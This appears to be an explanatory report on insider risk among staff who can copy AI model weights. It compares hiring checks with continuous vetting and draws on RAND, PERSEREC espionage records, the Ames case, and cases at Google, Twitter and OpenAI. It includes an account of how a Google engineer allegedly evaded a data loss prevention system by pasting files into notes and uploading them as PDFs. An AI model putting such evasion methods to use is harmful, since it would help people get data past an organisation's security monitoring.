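# Continuous evaluation versus one-time hiring checks for staff with access to AI model weights

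## Hiring checks, repeat checks and continuous vetting

Continuous evaluation is any repeated or ongoing assessment of whether a current employee should keep access to something sensitive. A hiring check is a background check that an employer completes once, before a person starts work. Governments have long reassessed staff who handle secrets, and nuclear plants reassess staff who can reach vital equipment. More recently, security researchers have proposed the same for a much smaller group, the employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies who can copy the companies' models. The main argument for continuous evaluation is that a hiring check describes a person on one date, and a debt, a grievance or an approach by a foreign intelligence service can come years later. The objections concern cost, privacy, trust and whether repeated checks detect what matters.

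### Model weights and the people who can reach them

An AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers, learned in training, that determines how the model behaves. Training is expensive. A RAND (2024) study of how to protect weights from theft cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a trained model costs far less, under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) according to RAND. Someone who copies the weights therefore gets a trained model without paying to train it. They still need computing hardware and the model's architecture, which is the layout the numbers fit into, but they may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

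Weight access is the technical ability to read, copy, move or alter a model's weights. Customers who use the model through a chat window do not have it, and neither do most of the developer's own staff. The developer can log what users ask, block some requests and close accounts, but these controls do not apply to a copy running on somebody else's servers, and nobody can recall that copy.

The jobs that bring weight access are mostly technical. Researchers who train a model or fine-tune it (adjust it after the main training) often have access, as do the engineers who run the servers and storage. Many interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, also have it because the popular software for that work reads the weights in full. RAND also treats work as sensitive if it involves code that can reach the weights, or code and settings that affect their security. This includes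 the work of some programmers who never open the weights. A lawyer or salesperson at the same company may use the model all day without access to its weights.

Experts disagree about how many people should be in this group. RAND defines five security levels, and the third is the first meant to stop insiders. At that level, RAND would let no more than 100 people run their own code on servers that hold the weights, with a tight limit on how much data comes out. No more than 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 could make copies. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought even these limits were too loose and wanted the total in the low tens. Others said such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Under any of these limits, the group is small enough for an employer to consider each member individually.

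Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or by carelessness. RAND's interviewees generally agreed that it is a significant danger to model weights, although only two of the 32 specialised in insider threats. Carelessness is a large part of the risk, and checking an employee's debts or foreign contacts does very little to reduce it. Access rules can help against both careless and deliberate harm. One example is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to approve or perform a sensitive action. RAND would apply it to changes in sensitive code.

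### What a hiring check covers

An ordinary private hiring check confirms the applicant's identity, searches for a criminal record, and verifies past jobs and degrees. For some posts, often those that involve money, it includes a credit history. Employers usually buy the check from a specialist company. US law calls the result a consumer report, meaning information about a person that a reporting company supplies for purposes such as employment. A decision against the person based on that report, such as a dismissal or a refusal of promotion, is an adverse action. Both terms also apply when an employer wants a new report on a current employee.

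A hiring check covers only what happened before the employer reads it. An employer can look further back and ask more people, but the check still won't cover anything that happens later. It helps to sort risks by when they begin and whether anyone could have found them at the time of hiring.

A competent hiring check finds some risks that already exist, such as a fraud conviction or a claimed degree that the university never awarded. The employer then knows about them when deciding whether to hire. Repeating the check adds little for these risks, beyond catching what the first one missed.

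Other risks already exist at hiring but are hidden. The clearest case in RAND's catalogue of attacks is candidate placement, in which an intelligence service recruits and trains people before they apply for a job and helps them become strong candidates. The service need not know in advance which employer it wants to enter, because many organisations select on similar criteria and an agent trained years ago needs only small adjustments. Such a person will probably pass the hiring check, having been prepared for it. Reassessment can help because it provides more chances to discover a payment, a journey or a slip. But it helps less if it only repeats the same search of the same records, since a file that was clean at hiring will probably still be clean.

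A few hidden facts surface just because someone checks again. In Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021), the director of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US government background investigations, described an employee under investigation for ties to a terrorist organisation. DCSA received the warning three days after the employee was enrolled in automated checks. The investigation had very likely begun before the enrolment and came to DCSA's attention only because the checks had started. Without them, the employee's next full background investigation might have been eight years away.

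A hiring check cannot detect the remaining risks, because they arise later. An employee who was solvent and content on joining may run into debt, fall out with a manager or meet a generous stranger at a conference. RAND describes recruitment methods that make loyalty at the start weak protection. A recruiter can hide that they work for a foreign state and pose as someone who shares the employee's cause. If the employee thinks AI is advancing too fast, the recruiter can present the theft as a way to slow it down. Extortion can start with the target copying one harmless-looking file as a favour, after which the recruiter threatens to report the copying unless more files follow.

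Reassessment matters most for these later risks, because the employer has no other occasion to learn of them. Recruitment and financial trouble also tend to take time, and they can leave traces before any weights are stolen. In practice, the line between these risks and hidden risks is less clear. For example, a person may have held political convictions for decades that become dangerous only when a recruiter discovers them.

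### Four ways to reassess

A reassessment is a decision, made after hiring, to keep, narrow or withdraw a person's access. It requires new information, which an employer can get by investigating again at fixed intervals, receiving automated alerts from records, requiring staff to report on themselves, or relying on what colleagues notice and computer systems detect.

The delay between an event and its discovery has up to three parts: the time the event takes to leave a trace, the wait until the next check, and the time a person needs to judge the findings. More frequent checks shorten only the wait. If checks come every *T* months and events happen at random times between them, the wait averages *T*/2 and can be as long as *T*.

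For decades, the US government rechecked cleared staff through periodic reinvestigation, a full new background investigation on a set schedule. The interval was five or ten years, according to Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting* (2025), so a new problem would wait an average of two and a half or five years for the next investigation. These reinvestigations required a great many investigators. DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Employers can choose a shorter interval. RAND suggests extensive screening every six months for employees with weight access, which would reduce the average wait to three months. The advantage of a full investigation is its breadth, because investigators can ask people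 about matters that no database holds.

**Record alerts.** An alert is a notice that a new record, such as an arrest or a debt, may concern an enrolled person. Alerts are the core of continuous vetting, the US government's current method, which combines automated record checks between investigations with human review of the results. The trade article *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation* explains that the government used the term "continuous evaluation" for an earlier programme, which supplemented reinvestigation with automated checks in seven categories, including credit, criminal activity and foreign travel. This report otherwise uses the term in the broad sense given at the start.

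Alerts can be very fast. The DCSA director told reporters that a charge of driving under the influence will "come in the next day" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). He also described an alert about a fugitive warrant for attempted murder, which DCSA received and confirmed five and a half years before the employee's next reinvestigation. In slides for its contractors, DCSA (2021) said alerts typically came two years and seven months before the next reinvestigation for Top Secret clearances and seven years and one month before it for Secret ones. The Top Secret figure is close to half of a five-year cycle, as expected from the arithmetic above.

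All of this comes from the agency that runs the system, and the anecdotes are presumably its best. They are good evidence that the system works quickly when police record an event on the day it happens. They are weaker evidence for problems that reach a database slowly, and no evidence for problems that never reach one.

After an alert, staff first assess whether it is valid, then gather facts, and then decide whether to uphold, suspend or revoke the person's clearance (DCSA, 2022). The last step is adjudication, the human judgement of whether known facts about a person are compatible with access. The process need not end badly for the employee, since DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes working with the person to resolve a problem before it grows. The Department of Homeland Security reported an average review time of 13 days per alert, according to Jamison (2026) in *Contractors Seek DCSA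 Metrics on Continuous Vetting*.

**Self-reporting** requires staff to disclose events such as foreign contacts, travel, arrests or serious debt. The employer may learn of an event within a day or two if the employee complies, but there is no limit on the delay if the employee does not. US staff with security clearances had this duty throughout the years of periodic reinvestigation. Valerie Kerben, a former adviser at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, told Federal News Network that people forgot to report marriages, foreign travel, arrests and lawsuits.

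The 2021 slides give a rough idea of how much goes unreported. DCSA counted 44,000 valid alerts, of which 19,000, or 43 percent, concerned matters not previously known. If DCSA sorted alerts then as the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) sorts them now, the employee or a third party had already reported the other 57 percent. This suggests that self-reporting works better than one might expect, at least for arrests and money troubles, which made up most of the alerts and which people know can be discovered anyway. Someone hiding a foreign handler has a strong reason to stay silent, and the figures cannot show how often that happens.

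How quickly colleagues or monitoring systems detect a problem depends on what there is to notice. A log of who accessed the weights can trigger an alert within minutes, and RAND recommends automated detection of unusual activity along with manual review of samples. It also mentions decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when anyone opens it, though many experts doubt that decoys work. These systems mostly detect what people do on computers, so a theft may have already begun by the time they raise an alert.

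Colleagues can notice something much earlier, such as a change of mood or an unexplained interest in other people's projects. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. They may still have noticed only after the theft, and may not have told anyone. No typical delay can be given for colleagues because so much depends on whether they think it is safe and worthwhile to speak up.

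### A debt that begins in month 14

In a hypothetical case, an engineer with weight access passes a hiring check in month 0. In month 14, just after that month's automated query, she falls behind on a large loan. The table compares how long it takes for a check to first find the debt if the lender reports it immediately and if the lender takes three months to report it.

| Method | Discovery if the lender reports at once | Discovery if the lender takes three months |
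|---|---|---|
| Reinvestigation every ten years | Month 120, after 106 months | Month 120, after 106 months |
| Reinvestigation every five years | Month 60, after 46 months | Month 60, after 46 months |
| Screening every six months | Month 18, after 4 months | Month 18, after 4 months |
| Monthly alerts | Month 15, after 1 month | Month 18, after 4 months |

Under the five-year cycle, the engineer keeps her access for almost four years while her debt grows without the company's knowledge. Monthly alerts shorten that to between one and four months. Moving from five-year to six-month screening brings most of the gain, and moving on to monthly alerts adds little or nothing if lenders report slowly. The tie in the last column is partly due to chance timing; on average, screening every six months would detect the debt about two and a half months later than monthly alerts. Human review adds a little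 time to every row.

How the company should respond in month 15 is a separate question. Many people in debt never steal anything, so an adjudicator might reasonably leave her access unchanged, restrict it temporarily, or offer help with the debt.

The example also assumes that the engineer borrowed from an ordinary lender. If the money came from a friend, or from a new acquaintance who did not press for repayment, the loan would not appear in a credit file. Monthly alerts would miss it in month 15 and every month after. A full reinvestigation in month 60 might still uncover it if the investigator asked the right person. Otherwise the company would depend on the engineer to mention the loan, or on a colleague to wonder where the money came from.

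## When American spies began to spy, from the records and the Ames case

The engineer in the example above took her job honestly and ran into trouble only later. Most Americans caught spying since the Second World War also seem to have gained access first and decided to misuse it afterwards. The evidence comes mainly from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Department of Defense created in 1986 after a run of spy cases. The best known case was John Walker, a Navy radioman who had betrayed secrets for 20 years.

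### The PERSEREC records

PERSEREC keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to. Its coders work mostly from newspapers, biographies, court papers and other public sources. They do not require a conviction, so they include people who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. They also include people whom investigators stopped before they had passed anything on. By the fourth report in the series, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), the database held 209 people.

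Herbig sorts them by when they began spying: 68 between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s, and 67 between 1990 and 2015. Comparing these periods requires some care because the authorities came to treat more kinds of conduct as espionage. Classic espionage, which means passing controlled national security information to a foreign government, accounts for 95 percent of those who began in the 1980s but only 78 percent of those who began later. The others include leakers, exporters of restricted technology and thieves of trade secrets, whose cases come closest to those at technology companies.

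Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, studied the 150 cases then in the database and concluded that very few people apply for classified access in order to spy. They recommended that agencies put more of their effort into reassessing experienced staff.

The exceptions did lasting harm. A Cuban intelligence official recruited Kendall Myers, a university teacher, and told him to find a job in Washington with access to secrets. Myers became an analyst at the State Department, and he and his wife Gwendolyn worked for Cuba for three decades. Ana Montes trained in Cuba in 1985, where her instructors had her practise on a polygraph, or lie detector. She later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and reported to Havana for 17 years. Neither Myers nor Montes was a loyal employee who turned because of a debt or a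 quarrel at work. The database may also undercount such people, since a spy trained from the start is presumably harder to catch than someone who volunteers by telephoning an embassy.

For everyone else, Herbig's figures on age give a rough idea of how long they had served before they began spying, though a 45-year-old may have started the job last month. In the 1980s group, 56 percent were under 30, many of them young servicemen who tried to sell secrets and failed. Among those who began in 1990 or later, only 16 percent were under 30 and 51 percent were 40 or older. Some of the older spies had plainly served for years. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army lieutenant colonel working as a contractor in Hawaii, was 59 when he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference and began to give her classified information. Harold Nicholson joined the CIA in the 1980s and started selling its secrets to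 Russia in 1994.

No hiring check could have detected these decisions, and a repeat check might not have either. Of the 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later, investigators intercepted 19 before they passed anything, and another 14 lasted less than a year. Only 12 spied for five years or more. Even if the government had reinvestigated all 67 every five years, a check would have been certain to fall within the period of spying only in those 12 cases. But 29 of the 67 were not being reinvestigated because they held no clearance when they began. Some had an accomplice with access, some relied on memory, and others passed unclassified material. They made up 43 percent of the group, compared with 18 percent for the 1947–1979 group.

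Volunteers outnumber recruits in every period, making up 51 percent of the earliest group, 64 percent of the 1980s group and 59 percent of the latest. This limits the value of a duty to report foreign contacts, since a volunteer has no suspicious approach to report until he makes one himself. Foreign intelligence services recruited 59 percent of the recruits in the latest group, and friends or relatives recruited the rest. People can also disguise the contacts they do report. Bishop had to disclose his contacts with foreigners, so he entered the student on the forms under a masculine version of her name.

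### Money, loyalty and trouble at home

A check might still find the trouble that comes before the spying, though how often it could depends partly on motive. Herbig's coders gave each person a main motive and recorded any lesser ones. She calls this judgement subjective because it rests on written accounts, and caught spies tend to describe their motives favourably. The table gives her percentages for main motives. The percentages in the "any strength" rows are her counts of each motive divided by the number of people in the period.

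| Motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, as main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Money, at any strength | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalty, as main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Divided loyalty, at any strength | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement, as main motive | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Disgruntlement, at any strength | 25% | 30% | 30% |

Divided loyalty means putting another country or cause before the United States. In the latest period it is almost as common a main motive as money, and a search of somebody's finances is unlikely to reveal it. Often there is no payment to find. Among spies in the latest group for whom Herbig could establish whether they were paid, 68 percent received nothing. Disgruntlement is seldom the main motive, but it has played some part in about three cases in ten since 1980, and a record of debts and arrests would not show it.

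Herbig gives figures on personal troubles for all 209 people together. Before they began spying, 68 of them (33 percent) reportedly had trouble with debt. In the six months before they began, 19 had separated or divorced, 20 had marital problems, 20 had started an affair and seven had lost a relative or close friend. One person can appear in several of these counts, and the true numbers may be higher because many of the files have gaps. In the smaller 2002 set, Herbig and Wiskoff found that a quarter had been through a personal crisis in the months before they decided to spy.

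Herbig distinguishes a crisis that builds over months from the trigger that pushes someone to act. Her example is a person going through a divorce who is barely coping until one more lawyer's bill arrives. She identifies an immediate financial crisis as the trigger in 16 cases and a conflict at work or in private life in another 16.

While they were spying, 44 of the 209 spies showed wealth that their known income could not explain, which a check that looks only for debt would miss.

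### The critical-path model

Many people divorce or fall into debt without betraying anyone. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), an article by Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes what else contributes. In their model, risk accumulates in a person over time, usually through four steps.

The critical pathway to insider risk begins with predispositions, which people bring to the job. Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* lists personality and psychiatric problems, earlier violations, and risks in a person's social network. A hiring check might find these, especially the violations.

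The model's next element is stressors, which are changes that take a great deal of energy to adapt to. Divorce, bereavement, debt and demotion are examples, but a marriage or a promotion can also count. The effect depends on the person, so under the model a divorce is not a warning sign on its own. Herbig describes a 2006 Carnegie Mellon University study that compared spies with employees who had sabotaged computer systems. It found that predispositions influenced what these people experienced as stressful, how much of the stress they brought on themselves and how they reacted to it.

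The third step is concerning behaviour, such as breaking security rules or struggling to control one's conduct at work. At this step, colleagues and managers have evidence beyond the person's private circumstances.

The last step is a poor response by the organisation. Managers may ignore the behaviour, or they may punish it in a way that deepens the grievance. The Carnegie Mellon researchers found that many organisations had overlooked rule violations, while in other cases the organisation's own sanctions were among the stressful events that made harm more likely. Brian Orr, a civilian engineer at an Air Force laboratory, lost his access in 2011. He responded by retiring, and took with him technical data he already had about the network that controls military satellites. He later sold it to an FBI agent posing as a representative of China.

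Real cases need not follow this order. A stressor or a clumsy sanction can come at any point, and mitigating factors can lower the risk. The last step is the most practical part of the model for an employer, because it is the only one the employer controls.

Shaw and Sellers base the model on academic studies of insiders who did harm and on collections of detailed case reports. Analysts who use it tend to value it as a rule of thumb that fits their experience. That use is reasonable, but saying the model fits analysts' experience is a much weaker claim than saying it can pick out future spies.

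### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames was a CIA officer who sold the identities of American agents to the Soviet Union and later to Russia. This led to the deaths of at least ten intelligence sources and compromised more than 100 operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu* (1994). The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994, when he was 52. Several official inquiries followed, including the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) and an investigation by the CIA Inspector General, who reported on the case at the direct request of the committee's leaders.

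Ames had worked full-time for the CIA for 23 years when he approached the Soviets in April 1985. His first marriage had broken down, and the separation and a new relationship had left him in debt. According to Herbig, he apparently spied because he needed $50,000 to pay off his debts. Ames later told an interviewer that the money had mattered less for what it could buy than as proof that he was not a failure.

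The table sets the main events beside what an automated check of financial records, had one existed, could have shown at the time.

| Date | Event | What a financial check could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | The CIA hires Ames full-time | Nothing about 1985 |
| 1984 to early 1985 | His marriage ends and his debts grow | Rising balances, and any missed payments |
| April to May 1985 | He offers secrets at the Soviet embassy in Washington and receives $50,000 in cash | Nothing yet |
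| October 1985 and February 1986 | He makes cash deposits of more than $10,000 | The bank's reports to the US Treasury |
| May 1986 | He passes a routine polygraph | Both reports, already on file |
| 1989 | He buys a house for $540,000 without a mortgage | A price far beyond his salary, but only in a comparison of property and pay records |
| November 1989 | A colleague reports his spending | The same facts |
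| December 1990 | The CIA's counterintelligence staff ask its security office to look into him | The same facts |
| April 1991 | He passes another polygraph | The same facts |

A check might have prevented the espionage altogether only in the months before April 1985. A credit file could have shown Ames's debts, but if he was still making his payments, an alert for missed payments would not have gone off. Even if there had been an alert, the reviewer would have seen a mid-career officer going through an expensive divorce, which is not unusual. Once the Soviets had paid him, he could clear the debts, and his credit file would probably have looked healthier than before.

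Ames's cash deposits are a better argument for automation. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, so the government had a record of his unusual money about six months after he first went to the embassy. A computer that compared such reports with a list of CIA staff could have flagged him before the 1986 polygraph. The match would not have proved espionage, but it would have given the examiner something specific to ask about. Private employers could not run this check, because the Treasury does not share these reports with them.

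From late 1989 the CIA had information about Ames's wealth. A colleague had pointed out his house and spending, and the agency's own inquiry turned up the Treasury reports. But more than a year passed between the colleague's warning and the request of December 1990. Investigators also heard that the family of Ames's second wife, in Colombia, was rich, which seemed to explain the money. The FBI did not open a full investigation of Ames until 1993, and an analysis of his finances found $1,326,310 that he could not explain. Faster alerts would have helped in 1985 and 1986, but by 1990 the CIA needed someone to check whether the money really came from his wife's family.

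The Ames case fits the critical path well. Ames had a divorce and debts, then behaved in ways that people noticed, and his employer did little about it. The Los Angeles Times wrote of the agency's long tolerance of a mediocre officer. But the good fit is unsurprising, because researchers built the model from cases of this kind.

Ames was not the only spy to get through a review. Herbig and Wiskoff counted at least six Americans who went through screening and kept their clearances while they were spying. They concluded that vetting is not designed to identify espionage in progress and had not done so. Harold Nicholson's case is some evidence against that conclusion. He failed a routine polygraph in October 1995, about 16 months after he began selling secrets. Investigators then watched him and examined his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. Ames had passed two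 polygraphs, so the two cases together are little guide to how reliable polygraphs are. But they suggest that a repeat check is much more useful when someone follows up on the result.

Still, the way Nicholson was caught is unusual. Surveillance and tips make up about three-fifths of the known methods of detection in each of Herbig's periods. She puts polygraph results and financial analysis in a mixed category of other methods, and says the financial analysis was done on people already under suspicion.

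### The missing comparison group

Everyone in the PERSEREC database spied or tried to. To learn whether debt predicts spying, one would also need to know how many of their honest colleagues were in debt, and PERSEREC has no figure for that. If 33 percent of the colleagues had debt trouble, the same share as among the spies, an employee's debts would give no information about whether he was a spy. If 11 percent did, debt would be three times as common among spies.

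Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 percent of the spies had shown at least one of the problems that government guidelines list as security concerns. But they warned that these problems are too common among cleared staff, and espionage too rare, for the problems alone to predict it. The rarity of espionage also determines how many false alarms a system like Trusted Workforce 2.0 must produce.

The database also covers only people who were caught and whose cases became public. A spy who buys a large house is easier to notice than one who takes no money, so the figure for unexplained wealth is probably too high for spies in general. After an arrest, reporters and investigators also search for debts and affairs, but nobody searches the lives of the spy's colleagues in the same way. Gaps in the files, on the other hand, make such problems look rarer than they were, because a coder cannot record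 a debt that no source mentions. It is hard to say which of these errors is larger.

A better study would match each spy with several colleagues of the same age, agency and level of access, and the people coding the files would not know who had spied. The US government has the records to attempt this, but a company where 100 people have access to the most sensitive systems would have too few cases to learn from its own experience.

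The evidence on timing is stronger. Most known spies turned after they had gained access, and showing this requires no comparison with people who didn't spy. Showing that personal crises come just before spying does require a comparison, but it can be with other months in the same person's life. If all 209 people had gone through one separation and one divorce, each at a random moment in a 20-year career, each event would have had a one in 40 chance of falling in a particular six-month period. About ten people would then have had one or the other in the six months before they began spying. Herbig counted 19, even though many of the 209 presumably never divorced.

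This calculation is rough. Reporters' interest in a spy's marriage could explain part of the excess, and a secret plan to spy could itself have strained some of the marriages. Still, the calculation gives a manager some reason to offer help to an employee going through a divorce, though nowhere near enough to suspend that employee's access.

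## Foreign contacts of employees at Google, Twitter and OpenAI

Most of the cases in the PERSEREC database concern government secrets. Three cases at private technology companies also combine inside access with a foreign connection. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets from Google. Prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of working for Saudi Arabia; a court has sentenced one, and the other fled abroad. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations and has not yet stood trial. Prosecutors have not accused anyone in these three cases of taking model weights.

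### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked at several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. At Google he helped develop the software for the data centres where the company trains and runs large AI models. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them.

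The dates below come mainly from two Justice Department press releases. *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* covers the March 2024 charges, and *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* covers the trial.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Google hires Ding as a software engineer |
| 21 May 2022 | He begins copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account |
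| About 13 June 2022 | The head of a young Chinese technology company emails him about a post as its chief technology officer |
| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | He stays in China and joins meetings to raise money for that company |
| April or early May 2023 | The copying stops, after more than 500 files |
| By 30 May 2023 | He has founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and is acting as its chief executive |
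| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | A colleague scans his badge at a Google building in the US while he is in China |
| December 2023 | He downloads the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigns |

The jury's theft verdict establishes that Ding did the copying. The badge scans come from the indictment, and the trial evidence included his undisclosed work for Chinese companies.

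The files described Google's custom AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a specialised network card. They were less immediately useful than a copy of a trained model's weights, because anyone who obtained them would still have had to build the supercomputer and train a model on it. But Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

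Google already had defences against this kind of theft. In the original indictment, the Justice Department described a data loss prevention system, which monitors certain transfers out of the company's network, and logs of employees' activity, including file transfers to storage services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Ding allegedly got around the data loss prevention system by pasting the contents of Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Software looking for Google's own documents presumably didn't recognise the PDFs. The logs may well have recorded the uploads, but that would help only if a person or a program examined them.

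Google appears to have discovered the problem in December 2023, more than 18 months after the copying began. Ding uploaded more files that month, which alarmed the company, according to NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets*. In the last days of the year, Google also learned that he had appeared in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, according to the indictment as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Security staff reviewed camera footage and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge. That employee, whom Mint identifies as an intern, told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would seem to be at work.

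Ding began copying files about three weeks before the June 2022 emails. He may have been talking to the company earlier, or he may have started collecting files with no particular buyer or employer in mind. If he had reported the job offer on the day it arrived, Google would have learned of it after he had copied the first files, but early enough to prevent most of the copying.

In February 2025 prosecutors added charges, bringing the total to seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The jury found Ding guilty of all 14 on 29 January 2026 after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The espionage verdicts, which required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, were later set aside.

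In June, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, writing that there was overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasons: the trial had produced no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he intended to give anyone in it trade secrets. At most, Ding had formed an intention to make money from the Chinese government by late 2023, when the copying for which the jury convicted him was already over.

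On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is challenging his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

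In the judge's reading, Ding was an engineer who wanted to start a company and stole from his employer to do it. A review limited to contact with foreign officials or intelligence services might have found nothing, because the court saw no proof of such contact while he was copying files. Questions about outside jobs, company shares and long absences would have been much more relevant to his case.

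### Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah at Twitter

The Twitter case concerns information about users of the social network, now called X. Abouammo and Alzabarah joined the company in 2013, and prosecutors allege that a Saudi official cultivated them afterwards. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* announced the case in 2019 and also named a third man, Ahmed Almutairi, who did not work at Twitter.

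Prosecutors say the two employees looked up private details of people who criticised the Saudi government, including email addresses, dates of birth and IP addresses, and passed them on. Someone could use these details to work out who an anonymous critic was and where they lived. Being identified could harm a dissident with family in Saudi Arabia far more than losing a trade secret harms a company.

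According to Courthouse News' *Judge May Free Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case*, prosecutors accused Abouammo of opening the private data of two users, one of them a prominent critic with more than a million followers. They accused Alzabarah of opening the data of 6,000 users between May and November 2015, or about 40 every working day. Two lookups in a year would be hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Forty a day might also be ordinary for someone who investigates spam or abuse, but a manager who knew Alzabarah's job could have judged whether it was ordinary for him.

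According to prosecutors, the Saudi government paid Abouammo $300,000 and gave him a luxury watch. His lawyer told the court in 2019 that the evidence against him was not strong. The indictment of 19 November 2019 accused all three men of acting as agents of Saudi Arabia without notifying the US Attorney General, as the law requires. It also accused Abouammo of obstructing justice by giving the FBI false documents about the payments.

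Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia in 2015, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case Released on Bond*, so the claims about his 6,000 lookups remain allegations. Abouammo stayed in the United States, even after FBI agents searched his home in October 2018. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, lists both a sentencing and a re-sentencing, which means he was convicted on at least one count.

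Alzabarah left the United States about four years before he was indicted, which put him out of reach of American courts. An employer with evidence that someone is misusing access can remove that access the same day, but it cannot keep the person in the country. If it questions the employee before speaking to the police, it may lose the chance of a prosecution, but waiting for the police leaves the data exposed for longer.

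### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025. He earned $385,000 a year and received shares worth $2.2 million, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* reports that he had degrees from MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and had worked as an engineer at Meta for five years and as a founding engineer at a delivery startup. He had been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020 and had applied for citizenship.

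On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recording device behind the television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. Its main part was a small computer with a microphone, a model that sells on Amazon for $24. Prosecutors say Alfozan had put the device there two days earlier and was not authorized to enter the room.

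No camera covered the inside of the room at the time, but other cameras had filmed Alfozan nearby. OpenAI said it used AI to help identify the person responsible. By early October there was a camera in the room, and according to the complaint it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him and OpenAI dismissed him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

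The Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case is charged only with using a device to intercept, or try to intercept, oral communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty. AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes that the complaint does not allege spying. In a later filing, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

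OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The company has an interest in saying so, and it made the statement early in the investigation, but nothing in the later filings contradicts it. The filings concern documents and what people said in meetings. Someone without access to weights could have planted the same device, so tight rules on who can copy weights would not have protected those conversations.

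Prosecutors say that Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October 2026, with a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to come home and join a Saudi AI project. Alfozan agreed, they say, but would not leave until his OpenAI shares had vested. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that he was also applying to a leadership programme at the Misk Foundation in Riyadh.

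Some of the alleged conduct took place on OpenAI's own systems. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, Alfozan asked an internal tool about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with HUMAIN, the state AI company, and investigators reported access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs". The complaint says he also asked a workplace tool which rooms OpenAI's leaders and outside partners used. But questions about how to build and hide a recorder were put to a chatbot through his wife's account, where OpenAI was much less likely to notice them.

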